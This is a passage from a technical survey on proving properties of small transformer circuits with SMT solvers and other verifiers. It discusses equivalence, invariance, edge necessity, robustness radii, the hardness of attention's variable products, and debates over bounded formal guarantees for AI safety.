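Here the researcher defines a relation R that links two inputs when they differ only in ways that should not matter. In the example, R links inputs with the same opener and different fillers. The claim is that for every x and x′ in D, if R(x, x′) holds, then d(C, x) = d(C, x′).

To test this, the researcher puts two copies of the circuit into one formula, with the same weights but separate inputs. The formula requires the inputs to satisfy R and the decisions to differ. On the original domain, the solver returns unsat. When the domain also includes c, the solver returns a pair of inputs such as (d, a) and (d, c), whose decisions are d and s.

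A counterexample of this kind shows that the circuit decides differently on the two inputs, but not which decision is wrong. Invariance does not imply correctness, since a circuit that always decides for d passes the test and gets half the inputs wrong. The claim covers only decisions, so it still holds in the example even though changing the filler from a to b lowers z from 1.1 to 0.85.

If P ignores everything that R allows to vary, a proof that the circuit is equivalent to P also proves invariance on the same domain. P gives the same token for both inputs and the circuit agrees with P on both, so the circuit's two decisions are the same. Checking invariance is more useful when no reference program exists. For instance, a researcher may not know which pronoun a model should choose in a sentence, but may still require that the choice stay the same when a city's name changes.

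### Edge necessity

This claim says that for every edge e in the circuit, there is some x in D with d(C, x) ≠ d(C without e, x). The researcher sends one query per edge. Each query contains two copies of the circuit with a shared input, and one copy has the edge set to zero. A satisfying input shows that the edge matters. If the solver returns unsat for even one edge, the claim is false.

On the original four inputs, the example gives these results:

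| Deleted edge | What remains | Inputs whose decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| opener to hidden unit | h = 0.5 · filler | (s, b) and (d, a) |
| filler to hidden unit | h = opener | none |
| hidden unit to logits | logit(s) = 0 | (s, a) and (s, b) |

The edge from the filler is unnecessary. Without it, z is 1 for s and −0.1 for d, so every decision stays the same. A researcher who wanted a smaller circuit would remove it.

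On the larger domain, the same edge passes the test. Removing it changes the decision on the input (d, c) from s to d, so (d, c) is a valid witness and the edge counts as necessary. But d is the correct answer, so the edge passes only because it causes the error. Deleting it would make the circuit correct on all six inputs.

This can happen because the definition compares the circuit with a damaged copy of itself, not with P. Proving equivalence on the same domain first rules it out, because every decision of the intact circuit is then correct and any change must be from a correct token to an incorrect one. Without that proof, the researcher should check which of the two decisions matches P for each witness.

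The result also depends on zero ablation, since a different replacement value could give a different answer. It does not show that the circuit is as small as possible. Hadad and colleagues point out that parts that are individually necessary can sometimes be removed together.

### Robustness of the final residual

Robustness covers a continuous set of disturbances as well as the finite set of inputs covered by the other claims. Let r(x) be the circuit's final residual on input x, and let the disturbance η be a vector of the same length. The claim is that for every x in D and every η whose entries all lie between −ε and ε, r(x) + η gives the same decision as r(x).

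The solver checks the claim's negation by searching for an x in D and an η within these limits that lead to a different decision. The entries of η are real numbers, so no list of test cases could cover every possible η.

If the circuit has no final normalization, the answer follows from a short calculation. Each token t has an output vector u(t), its row in the output matrix, and possibly a constant b(t). Suppose the circuit chooses p over a rival q. The margin is

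m = (u(p) − u(q)) · r + b(p) − b(q).

Write w for the difference u(p) − u(q). Adding η to r changes the margin by

w · η = Σ w(i) · η(i), taken over all entries i.

The entries of η can be chosen independently, so the most harmful choice sets η(i) to −ε wherever w(i) is positive and to +ε wherever w(i) is negative. Together these entries lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w, which is the L1 norm of w. The decision is therefore safe exactly when

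m > ε · ‖w‖₁,

and the largest safe disturbance, the robustness radius, is

ρ = m / ‖w‖₁.

For example, if w = (2, −1) and the margin is 0.6, then the radius is 0.6/3 = 0.2. Lowering the first entry of the residual by 0.2 and raising the second by 0.2 reduces the margin by 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is just enough for a tie.

This radius is exact because no disturbance smaller than it changes the decision, while the harmful choice of η does so just above it. With more than two candidates, the researcher calculates the ratio for each rival and takes the smallest.

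In the worked example, the final residual is the single number z. The output vector is 1 for s and 0 for d, so ‖w‖₁ = 1 and each radius equals the margin in the first table. The smallest radius is 0.11, for the input (d, a), so the solver would return unsat for ε = 0.1 and sat for ε = 0.12. In the sat case, one solution is η = 0.12, which moves z from −0.09 to 0.03.

No input in the example produces z = 0.03, even with filler c. The assignment refutes the robustness claim for that ε, but it doesn't show that the circuit fails on any prompt.

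In the model without normalization, the formula determines robustness for every input. A final normalization step invalidates the formula because the disturbance passes through that step before reaching the output matrix. With BandNorm, Somani's verifier first records which linear case applies to the undisturbed residual. Next, it tries to prove that the same case applies for every allowed η, and then that no decision changes within that case. If it can't prove that the same case applies, it returns "unknown". It returned this result for one retrained BandNorm model, although no counterexample turned up at any tested radius. Exactly half the inputs in each task lay close to a boundary between cases.

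#### Where the disturbance enters

The robustness check adds the disturbance to the circuit's last vector, after every attention head and MLP block has run. So a robustness proof doesn't cover misspelled words, replaced tokens or small changes to an embedding.

For the example, the table compares the radius at the final residual with the radius at the filler's embedding, which is how far the embedding can move before the decision changes.

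| Input | Radius at final residual | Radius at filler embedding |
|---|---|---|
| s, a | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| s, b | 0.83 | 1.66 |
| d, a | 0.11 | 1.84 |
| d, b | 0.135 | 2.34 |

The most fragile input is (d, a) at the final residual but (s, b) at the embedding. LeakyReLU shrinks negative values to a tenth, so the d inputs have small margins at the output, but it shrinks disturbances to those inputs too. Replacing a with c moves the embedding by 2.2, more than the 1.84 that (d, a) can tolerate, so the decision fails there.

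When Hadad and colleagues compare a circuit with the full model, they let the input itself vary by up to a chosen amount around each of several sample points. These changes pass through every component of both networks, which makes the query harder to solve. The query also tests whether the circuit agrees with the model, rather than whether one decision is stable.

#### What ε means

The number ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the final residual. Multiplying z by ten and reducing the output vector for s from 1 to 0.1 leaves every logit and decision the same. This makes the circuit no more reliable, but it raises the smallest radius from 0.11 to 1.1.

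A report of a radius should therefore include the typical size of the residual's entries. In Somani's GPT-2-scale model, the fixed standard deviation near the output is about 0.303, so an ε of 0.01 is roughly 3% of it. This comparison is approximate because 0.303 describes the full model's residual stream, while a small circuit adds up far fewer contributions and may have a final residual of a different size.

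### Running every input instead

If the domain is a list of 128 prompts, a researcher could run the circuit on all of them. This would also be a proof, provided the list is complete.

The best support for this objection comes from the aircraft networks on which Katz and colleagues first tested Reluplex. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, put a rounding step in front of similar networks that moves each sensor reading to the nearest value on a grid. This leaves 860,672 possible combinations of the five inputs. Evaluating all of them on a single processor core took 0.384 seconds for a small network and 0.866 seconds for a larger one. The results can settle any number of claims that relate inputs to outputs. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal computation, took 0.622 and 171.239 seconds to check one claim about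 the same networks without the rounding step.

Enumeration can also run on the deployed code, so floating-point error cannot invalidate the result, and it needs no new encoding for a new type of network. However, the rounding step changes the system, which is acceptable only if the grid is fine enough. Language models do not need this step because their tokens are already discrete.

Enumeration becomes impractical as the inputs get longer. Gross and colleagues studied transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Four was the greatest length at which they could still run every sequence. Doing so took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and showed an average accuracy of 99.92%. Their shorter proofs avoid running every sequence by using what is known about the model's mechanism, but they guarantee lower accuracy. One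 checks only sequences with at most three distinct tokens and uses the model's structure to bound its behaviour on the rest. It takes about 2²⁵ operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.31%. A still shorter proof takes about 2²¹ operations and guarantees 70.2%.

These proofs do not use an SMT solver. A solver can also search a domain without listing every element, but this may take exponential time, so it does not solve the problem in general.

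Somani concedes much of the objection, writing that brute force is enough to check equivalence on his two small domains. He treats the equivalence result mainly as a check on the encoding. He gives four reasons for using the solver, though they are not equally strong: it gives all the claims a common form, finds witnesses for edge necessity, returns counterexamples to failed explanations and covers continuous disturbances.

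Enumeration can also check equivalence on any domain small enough to list, and any mismatch it finds is a concrete counterexample. Checking invariance requires no further runs, because the researcher can store the 128 decisions and compare those of related inputs.

Enumeration can also answer the existential query of whether an edge has a witness. The researcher runs the intact circuit on every input, then repeats this with each edge deleted in turn. This takes 512 runs for Somani's quote circuit, which has three edges, and 896 for his bracket circuit, which has six. For each edge, the runs either produce a witness or prove that none exists in the domain.

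Robustness is the exception, because running the circuit on sampled disturbances can't rule out failures at the ones in between. Even so, calculating the radius requires no search if the circuit ends in an affine map. One run per input gives the margin, and one division gives the radius. A solver is useful when the disturbance passes through operations with several linear cases, such as a final BandNorm or an MLP block.

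A common form for queries makes them easy to extend. In the code above, the researcher could edit one line to replace the filler's two listed values with the whole range from −0.3 to 0.2, and the solver would then prove the claim for infinitely many embeddings, which enumeration could not do. But an encoding can contain mistakes that a direct run of the circuit avoids, so running the listed inputs remains a useful check even when a solver has proved the claim.

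### What a bounded guarantee is worth

In *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Somani defends guarantees that cover a limited domain. He argues that the goal of interpretability should be to debug models by finding the mechanism behind a failure, changing it, and certifying that the change removes the failure without causing others within that domain.

He compares this with large conventional programs. Engineers can prove that particular routines use memory safely, or that a repair closes a security hole without breaking specified functions, even though nobody can prove that the Chrome browser will never crash. He expects language models to have many separate guarantees of this kind, each exact within its own domain. He also accepts that more than one circuit may explain a behaviour. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) similarly observes that the proofs of Gross and colleagues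 and of Hadad and colleagues certify how a model or a circuit behaves but do not identify a unique true circuit.

Somani adds that if a model has another route to the same behaviour, formal search will find it. This holds only if the query includes that route. A query about an isolated circuit excludes the rest of the model, so the solver cannot find a bypass that runs outside the circuit.

The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated method that studies a network trained to add numbers and writes a Python program for the algorithm it finds. The verification language Dafny then proves that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example but proposes that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. The proof covers only the extracted program. The network might give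 different answers for some numbers, so a claim about the network would also need a proof that the two are equivalent.

Critics have mostly attacked these larger hopes. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal verification works by deduction within fully specified systems of symbols, and that the real world can rarely be described so completely. For example, engineers on the Perseverance rover mission used a tool called PropCheck to verify that bugs in the lander's software would not cause a failure. This guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. The paper cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so such a proof cannot address the other 80% or so.

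Dickson also doubts that anyone can specify the harms that matter most. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, one would have to model its effects on the human body. A proof that a chatbot never misinforms would need a definition of misinformation that covers cases such as genuine photographs that mislead when shown out of context. He still expects formal verification to help find bugs in the software of power plants, cars and AI systems.

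A commenter on the same post objects that Dickson attacks the most extreme version of the proposals. The commenter says some of the researchers Dickson criticises had narrower guarantees in mind, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. This brings the two sides closer, because a guarantee about a list of pathogens is itself bounded.

Most of Dickson's objections do not apply to Somani's circuit claims, which concern the order of a few logits rather than events in the world and so need no model of biology or society. But quote closing has a specification that fits in one line, while deception and harmful advice have no reference program, and a solver cannot help to write one. How useful bounded guarantees are for safety therefore depends on whether researchers can find properties exact enough to encode and close enough to the harm they want to prevent.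 Somani's proofs concern quotes and brackets, so they do not yet test this.

In another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a developer of the software-testing library Hypothesis separates four levels: the property people want, the specification that should ensure it, the implementation, and reality. Each step between them can introduce an error. The speaker supports formal methods as one approach among several, but thinks even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for current tools and would rather researchers examined specific threats directly. The speaker also says that treating floating-point numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions irrelevant, which is too strong for small circuits with wide margins. A rounding error much smaller than the margin cannot change the decision, though someone still has to bound that error.

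One of Dickson's objections applies directly to circuit proofs. Even if a proof is correct, a user has to know that it describes the system they are using. Anyone with a copy of the weights can compare them with the file the researcher verified, but someone who uses a model over the internet cannot see which weights produced the answer.

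## Why products in attention leave linear arithmetic

An attention head multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Linear real arithmetic excludes such products, and replacing softmax with sparsemax does not remove them.

### The two products in a head

For input vectors x(1), x(2), and so on, a sparsemax head at position i performs four steps:

1. q = W_Q x(i), and for each position j up to i, k(j) = W_K x(j) and v(j) = W_V x(j)
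2. s(j) = q · k(j) / √d, where d is the number of entries in q (**query times key**)
3. a = sparsemax of the scores s(1), …, s(i)
4. o = Σ a(j) · v(j) (**attention weight times value**)

Step 1 is linear and step 3 is piecewise linear. Steps 2 and 4 contain variable products, in which both factors may be unknown to the solver. Softmax attention differs only in step 3, so it contains the same two products.

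The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, and each query, key and value in a head has 64 entries. A head that reads ten positions therefore computes 640 products in step 2 and another 640 in step 4.

**Example – a head on single numbers**

Suppose the first position holds the number x and the second holds y, and the head uses each number as its own query, key and value. At the second position the scores are xy and y². While they differ by less than 1, sparsemax gives the weights (1 + xy − y²)/2 and (1 − xy + y²)/2, and the output is

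(x + y)/2 + y(x − y)²/2.

The last term has degree three. The output of a full-size head also has degree three, because the scores have degree two in the input vectors, the weights are linear in the scores, and multiplying by the values adds one more degree. If a second head takes the output of the first as input, the degree can reach nine. The solver doesn't have to expand these polynomials if the researcher declares a variable for each intermediate result. Each product in the equations then has at most two variables.

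Nonlinear real arithmetic can therefore express a sparsemax head exactly, but a solver may still take too long to answer a question about it. Somani calls his architecture representable for an SMT solver but not automatically tractable.

### When both factors are unknown

A product leaves linear arithmetic only if neither factor is a known number, and this depends on what the researcher allows to vary.

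| What varies | Query times key | Weight times value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the head reads | known numbers | known numbers |
| The vector at one earlier position | linear | two unknowns at that position |
| The vector at the query's own position | two unknowns in its score with itself, otherwise linear | two unknowns at that position |
| The vectors at both positions | two unknowns | two unknowns at both positions |

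In the small example, fixing y at 0.5 makes the scores linear in x. The output is still quadratic, because x affects both the first weight and the value that this weight multiplies.

The first row of the table covers all four of Somani's claims if the researcher checks them prompt by prompt. Equivalence, invariance and edge necessity compare decisions on listed prompts, and the robustness disturbance is added after the last head. So for each prompt, the researcher can calculate every query, key, attention weight and value in advance and give the solver only the remaining unknowns, if there are any.

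With sparsemax, this calculation is exact. It only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides fractions, and the divisor √64 in GPT-2's heads is 8. Softmax gives irrational weights, such as e/(e + 1) for the score 1 when the only other score is 0. A verifier can still enclose each weight between two nearby fractions, which proves the decision if the margin is larger than the resulting error.

Exact fractions get longer with each multiplication. An attention layer has degree three, so it can roughly triple the number of digits. This hardly matters in a circuit with one or two layers of heads, but twelve layers could lengthen the numbers by a factor of 3¹², or 531,441. Exact evaluation therefore suits shallow circuits better than a whole model.

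The products become an obstacle when:

- the input stays symbolic, because the domain is continuous or too large to list
- a disturbance enters before attention, for example in a token's embedding
- the researcher writes one formula for the whole domain and keeps every intermediate value as a variable.

The last of these is a choice of encoding. Once the solver has assigned the tokens, the equations determine every factor, but the solver still has to find their values by search.

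#### The difficulty at width 768

Somani writes that naive direct encodings of models at GPT-2 scale, where the residual stream has 768 entries, remain intractable. He attributes this to the two products of variables, sparsemax's supports, BandNorm's cases, the number of connections, the width and the sequence length.

For a listed prompt, most of these causes disappear. The width only adds arithmetic, and computing one query from 768 entries takes 768 × 64 = 49,152 multiplications, a small task even with fractions. The supports are known because the scores are known. Somani's statement therefore holds for formulas that leave the intermediate values open, which is consistent with his use of the word "naive".

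His later results partly support this reading. He evaluated a circuit of the same width separately on 1,280 prompts, and the whole verification took about 67 seconds. But that circuit contains no query-key products, because a symbolic program chooses the positions. The result shows that width alone is not an obstacle, but it does not show how long the same procedure would take with sparsemax heads.

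### Solving the products exactly

If the factors are unknown, the most direct option is to give the solver the products as they are. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) cites the classical result that real arithmetic with addition, multiplication and comparison is decidable, which means that some algorithm settles every such formula in a finite number of steps.

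The best-known complete method is cylindrical algebraic decomposition. It divides the space of possible assignments into finitely many cells so that no polynomial in the formula changes sign within a cell. Testing one point from each cell then determines whether the formula is satisfiable. For the equation xy = 1, the method needs seven cells: three for negative x (below, on and above the curve), one for x = 0, and three for positive x.

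The method finds these cells by eliminating one variable at a time, and each elimination can roughly square the number of polynomials. In the worst case, the number of cells grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables n, like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is 256 for three variables, over 4 billion for five, and a 309-digit number for ten. Many formulas are far easier than the worst case, but a single GPT-2 head introduces hundreds of variables.

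A "sat" or "unsat" answer is as conclusive as in linear arithmetic, although the values in a counterexample may be irrational. The solver can represent √2 exactly as a root of x² − 2, but the researcher has to round it before running the network. The main risk is that the solver runs out of time and returns "unknown".

Lu (2025), in *Neural network based method for solving SMT problems*, calls nonlinear real arithmetic a notoriously difficult class and translates its formulas into neural networks. Lu then gives these networks to α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Hadad and colleagues used to compare circuits with models. Lu supports this approach with illustrative case studies, which don't establish that network verifiers generally outperform SMT solvers on such formulas.

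### Splitting on a factor with few values

Linear arithmetic is sufficient if one factor can take only finitely many values. For example, if a head selects positions outright, each weight a is 0 or 1, and the product o = a · v becomes

(a = 0 and o = 0) or (a = 1 and o = v).

Both cases are linear. Proofs and counterexamples stay exact, but the number of cases can grow quickly. A program head selects its positions by a fixed symbolic rule, so it has no query-key product.

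Token inputs also limit the query to a finite list of values. In the first layer, the query at a given position depends only on the token there. With a vocabulary of 32 tokens, it has at most 32 possible values, and fixing it at any one of them makes the scores linear in the keys. In later layers, the query can depend on every earlier token, so it may have as many possible values as there are prompts. Splitting on the query then amounts to running the model on every input.

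*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) describes a much faster method for finding the largest possible output of a single softmax head along a chosen direction, such as the head's direct contribution to the score of one token over another. Each position has its own list of permitted tokens.

First, fix the query token. Let s(j) be the score of the token at position j and h(j) its value along the chosen direction. The output is the average of the values h(j), weighted by the exponentials of the scores. It exceeds a number λ exactly when

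Σ exp(s(j)) · (h(j) − λ) > 0.

Each term depends on the token at only one position, so the token that maximizes each term can be chosen separately. The method then adjusts λ until the largest possible sum is zero, and this λ is the worst case for that query. The largest such λ over all permitted query tokens is the worst case overall.

Ten positions with twenty permitted tokens each give 20¹⁰ prompts, or about 10 trillion, but the method needs only 20 × 9 × 20 = 3,600 scores between the query and the other positions, plus 20 scores of the query with itself. It bounds the worst case above and below to any chosen accuracy and returns the tokens that cause it. However, it requires the vectors at different positions to vary independently. The outputs of an earlier attention layer do not, because they depend on shared tokens.

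### Enclosing a product between planes

When both factors range over intervals, a researcher can replace the product with linear inequalities that contain it. Let x lie between l and u, and y between m and w. Then x − l and y − m are never negative, so neither is their product. Multiplying it out gives

xy ≥ l · y + m · x − l · m.

The other three combinations of end points give three more inequalities. Together the four are known as the McCormick envelope. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, and z is the solver's variable for their product, the envelope is

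z ≥ x + y − 1, z ≥ −x − y − 1, z ≤ x − y + 1, and z ≤ −x + y + 1.

These inequalities force z to equal xy at the corners of the square, but at x = y = 0, where the product is zero, they allow any z from −1 to 1.

Splitting the range of x at 0 tightens the envelope. For x between 0 and 1, the envelope includes z ≤ x and z ≥ −x, so it is exact at x = 0. At the centre of this half, where x = 0.5 and y = 0, it allows z to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. That is a width of 1, compared with 2 at the centre of the full range, and the other half is the same by symmetry.

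In general, the width at the centre is half the product of the two ranges' widths. The following figures apply this to one attention score in a GPT-2 head, which adds up 64 products and divides by 8:

| Each entry of the query and key varies by | Width for one product | Width for the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 either way | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 1 either way | 2 | 16 |

If two scores differ by at least 1, sparsemax gives the lower-scoring position a weight of zero. An envelope with a width of 16 therefore barely constrains where the head attends.

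#### Valid proofs and spurious counterexamples

As with the triangle around a ReLU, a proof that uses the envelope also holds for the real head, but a counterexample may rely on values that the head cannot produce.

For example, in the head on single numbers, the second position's score with itself is y², which is never negative. An envelope that treats the two factors as separate numbers between −1 and 1 allows y = 0 together with a score of −1, and the solver may base its counterexample on that impossible score. To check whether a counterexample is genuine, the researcher runs the head on the input the solver returned.

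If the counterexample is false, the usual next step is to split the domain and check each part with tighter bounds. This method is called branch and bound, and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes it as the state of the art. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends it to general nonlinear operations, with a rule for choosing what to split and a preparatory step that chooses where to split it.

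If the property holds with some margin, enough splitting will prove it, because the envelopes shrink towards the true product, but the splitting may never finish if the worst case is an exact tie.

### Mixed-integer programs for sparsemax transformers

Liao and colleagues keep the products exact and use an optimizer to search for the smallest change to an input that alters the network's prediction. They represent the choices inside sparsemax with variables restricted to 0 or 1, and the products with quadratic constraints. Their encoding of sparsemax sorts the scores and then divides by the size of the support, which adds more variables and another quadratic constraint. Declaring the threshold τ as a variable, as described earlier, avoids both the sorting and the division.

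They tested the method on a lane departure warning system. The system takes one second of driving data, recorded as ten time steps with 14 features each, and predicts whether the car will leave its lane to the left, to the right or not at all. The verified transformer had one layer with two heads of width 4, and a linear version of LayerNorm. Even though only the last of the ten time steps could change, the program had roughly 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables.

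Solving took an average of 2,367 seconds on five sample inputs, and at least one run reached the time limit of about an hour. Two additions reduced the average to 223 seconds. The first bounds each sparsemax weight before the search, using the fact that a weight is smallest when its own score is as low as possible and all other scores are as high as possible. The second searches small disturbances first and moves outwards in steps. If time runs out, the distance already searched is still a proven lower bound on the smallest harmful change.

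The paper then compared five transformers with five ordinary ReLU networks of similar size, using 20 inputs for each. For disturbances of total size up to 0.01, it verified the ReLU networks' predictions on all 100 inputs and the transformers' on 69, although the transformers were generally more accurate. The networks had only about 1,600 neurons, and all the data came from one driving dataset, so the comparison provides little evidence about language models.

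The encoding is exact, but the optimizer, Gurobi, calculates in floating point and accepts small constraint violations. Its report that no solution exists is strong numerical evidence, but weaker than an unsat result from an SMT solver using exact rational arithmetic. Gurobi's counterexamples are easy to check by running the network on them.

### Bounds that keep softmax

Most research on verifying attention keeps softmax and gives up exactness. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first robustness verification algorithm for transformers and applied it to sentiment analysis. The paper identified two difficulties that earlier networks had not posed. Attention multiplies or divides quantities that all depend on the change in the input, and a change at one position spreads to others.

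Bound propagation gives every intermediate quantity linear lower and upper bounds, calculated layer by layer from the input to the output. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes how to bound the query-key product and the rest of a self-attention layer this way. The calculation is fast because it does not search through cases. If the final bounds satisfy the property, the property is proved. Otherwise it remains undecided, and the verifier produces no counterexample.

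Research from 2026 has made these bounds tighter in several places.

**Scores that share a query**

Suppose a one-number query q lies between 1 and 3, and two keys are fixed at 2 and 1. The first score, 2q, lies between 2 and 6, and the second, q, lies between 1 and 3. A verifier that treats the scores as independent can conclude only that their difference lies between −1 and 5, so either score might be higher. But both scores use the same query, so their difference is 2q − q = q, which lies between 1 and 3, and the first score is always higher.

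*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tracks such differences directly and so keeps the shared query. To prove that a head attends most to one position, it only needs to show that this position's score exceeds all others. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the proof doesn't need to include it. Claims about how much weight a position receives still need bounds on softmax.

**The tightest use of score intervals**

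*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) assumes fixed values and a known interval for each score. It proves that the largest output occurs when each score is at one end of its interval. After the values are sorted, the number of candidates the verifier needs to compare grows only linearly with the number of positions.

For example, take the values 3, 1 and 0, with all scores between 0 and 1. The largest output is about 1.94, which occurs when the first score is 1 and the others are 0. Bounding each weight separately gives 2.30, because it allows the first two weights to reach their maximum at the same time. In tests on small image classifiers with attention, the new bound matched or outperformed the established bound propagation method α-CROWN and branch-and-bound methods, with a fraction of the computation.

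The paper also proves that score intervals alone cannot give a tighter bound. Any improvement has to use relations between the scores, or between scores and values.

**Scores and values together**

Ataei shows how much accuracy is lost without those relations. Suppose changing a token raises its score but lowers its value. Bounding the weight and the value separately pairs the highest weight with the highest value, a combination no input can produce. The resulting error and the change in the output both shrink in proportion to the change in the token, so the bound never becomes accurate relative to the change in the output.

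Ataei's relaxation adds variables for the products of attention weights and token disturbances, and links them to the disturbances. Its error shrinks with the square of the disturbance. In tests on the smallest GPT-2, its bound was tighter than α-CROWN's on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. The tests fixed the query so that the exact worst case was available.

This accuracy requires long solving times. With a varying query, the median was 22 seconds for a head that reads five positions and 382 seconds for one that reads thirteen. The disturbances apply to the normalized vectors that a single head reads, so the results do not cover a chain of heads or a whole circuit.

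### Limits from complexity theory

Ataei also proves that finding the worst case for one head is NP-hard, even with only two tokens. In the proof, each token varies within a box, with a separate interval for every entry, and the head's values are fixed. This leaves the query-key product as the only difficulty. A sum of such products is linear in each token separately, so its maximum lies at a corner of the boxes, and the number of corners doubles with every entry. Ataei uses these corners to encode maximum cut, a standard hard problem where the goal is to divide a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

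The same construction works for sparsemax, because when there are only two positions and their scores differ by less than 1, maximizing the first weight still means maximizing the score difference. Sparsemax makes exact encoding possible, but it doesn't remove this source of hardness.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can even bound the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range for every such head whose score varies over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. But Ataei gives a polynomial-time method for the worst case over boxes when the query is fixed.

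No one knows whether a complete algorithm exists for networks with exponentials. The logician Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether real arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable, and the problem is still open. Isac and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to deciding claims about feedforward networks that use ReLU, sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent and NLReLU as activation functions.

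A network that computes only weighted sums and NLReLU activations can still express products. For non-negative inputs, NLReLU computes ln(1 + x), and ln(1 + a) + ln(1 + b) = ln(1 + c) holds exactly when (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + c. The equivalence with Tarski's exponential function problem does not cover softmax attention, but softmax uses only exponentials and ordinary arithmetic, so a decision procedure for Tarski's problem would also settle claims about softmax attention.

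Computing the range of a network's output to within a chosen tolerance is NP-complete for a broad class of activation functions, including ReLU and sigmoid.

Other results concern token sequences of any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformer encoders, which read a whole sequence and, in their setting, classify it. They ask whether some input makes a given encoder produce a given output, and prove that no algorithm can answer this for every encoder in a class that uses exact numbers, sufficiently expressive position codes and hardmax, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions.

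Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether tiles with matching rules can fill a triangular grid of some size. No algorithm can decide this for every set of tiles. For any set of tiles, the proof constructs a four-layer encoder that accepts exactly the sequences that describe a correct tiling. Its attention heads look up each tile's neighbours so that later parts of the network can check the rules.

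Limiting the length of the input makes the question decidable, since only finitely many sequences are then possible. The question is NP-complete if running time is measured against the length limit. If running time is measured against the number of digits needed to write the limit, the question is complete for NEXPTIME, a class of problems that can require exponential time. A circuit's declared domain is finite, so the undecidability result does not apply to claims about it.

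Limiting the precision of the numbers also makes the question decidable, even for inputs of any length, but the question remains NEXPTIME-hard for encoders with arbitrary position codes. All these hardness proofs depend on hardmax, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether similar results hold for softmax.

In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove that deciding whether two fixed-precision transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, so it takes exponential memory in the worst case. They attribute this to how compactly transformers can describe sets of sequences, because the smallest equivalent finite automaton, a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time, can be doubly exponentially larger. Their result concerns equivalence on sequences of every length, whereas a circuit and its reference program only have to agree on the declared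 domain.

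## Direct and surrogate proofs for small circuits

If a solver can represent every operation in a circuit, researchers can encode the circuit itself, which Somani calls direct verification. Otherwise, they can encode a surrogate, a small network fitted to the circuit's behaviour. Somani tried both approaches on tasks with quotes and brackets.

### Two circuits encoded directly

For the direct approach, Somani used his small transformer with the 32-token vocabulary. It has about 8,000 parameters and uses sparsemax, LeakyReLU and BandNorm. He trained it jointly on quote closing and bracket type until it reached 100% accuracy on both. The bracket type task requires matching an opening square or curly bracket with the right closing one.

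Somani then extracted a circuit for each task from a coarse graph whose nodes are the embeddings, the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the logits. The quote circuit has three edges and the bracket circuit has six. The circuits have so few edges partly because each edge carries a whole vector from one component to another.

Before using the solver, Somani ran each circuit on all 128 inputs of its task in PyTorch, which runs the original model, to catch mistakes in the encoding. The verifier proved equivalence, invariance, edge necessity and robustness (at ε = 0.01) for both circuits.

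Proving edge necessity required a witness for each of the nine edges. Somani chose simple tasks to test the method, so the results are not evidence of how it performs on natural language.

### Branch certificates and the answer "unknown"

On each input, a piecewise-linear circuit follows one combination of linear cases, called a branch. A branch certificate proves that the circuit stays in that branch under every allowed disturbance. Without a certificate, Somani's robustness check returns "unknown".

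The certificates were enough for the first model. Somani retrained the BandNorm model for a matched comparison with a model without normalization, but verification of the retrained model returned "unknown" at every radius he tested, from 0.001 to 0.01. In each task, 64 of the 128 inputs lay close to a branch boundary, but he found no disturbance that changed a decision.

**Example – a safe decision without a certificate**

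Suppose the final residual is (2, 1.001, −1.001, −2), and BandNorm limits the sum of the positive entries to 3. The margin is the first entry of the normalized vector minus the second, and BandNorm's trained scaling has no effect.

The entries already average zero. The positive ones add up to 3.001, so BandNorm subtracts 0.0005 from each to bring the total down to 3. A disturbance of size ε can change this total by up to 2ε. With ε = 0.001, the total can fall to 2.999, where BandNorm doesn't change the positive entries. The circuit then takes a different branch, and the verifier can't issue a certificate.

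But the decision is safe. BandNorm either subtracts the same amount from both positive entries or subtracts nothing, so the margin is the same in both branches. The margin starts at 0.999, and a disturbance of 0.001 per entry lowers it to 0.997 at worst. Even with ε = 0.01, it stays at or above 0.979.

In Somani's experiment, "unknown" means only that the verifier could not reason across a branch boundary. It is not a counterexample, because it comes with no input and disturbance to run. Given enough time, a more thorough verifier could get a definite answer by encoding the branches on both sides of the boundary and checking each one. Until someone does that, the failure to find a changed decision does not prove robustness either.

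Somani suggests that the figure of exactly half comes from a class of inputs rather than random numerical noise. This would happen if, for example, every prompt with a double quote fell near a boundary. He observed the pattern with only one random seed.

*The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* had already stated that the conditions that select a branch need some margin, because otherwise a small change can invalidate the explanation. Ordinary training does not guarantee this margin. The two BandNorm models had the same kind of architecture, yet the verifier could prove robustness for only one of them.

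#### Why removing normalization helps

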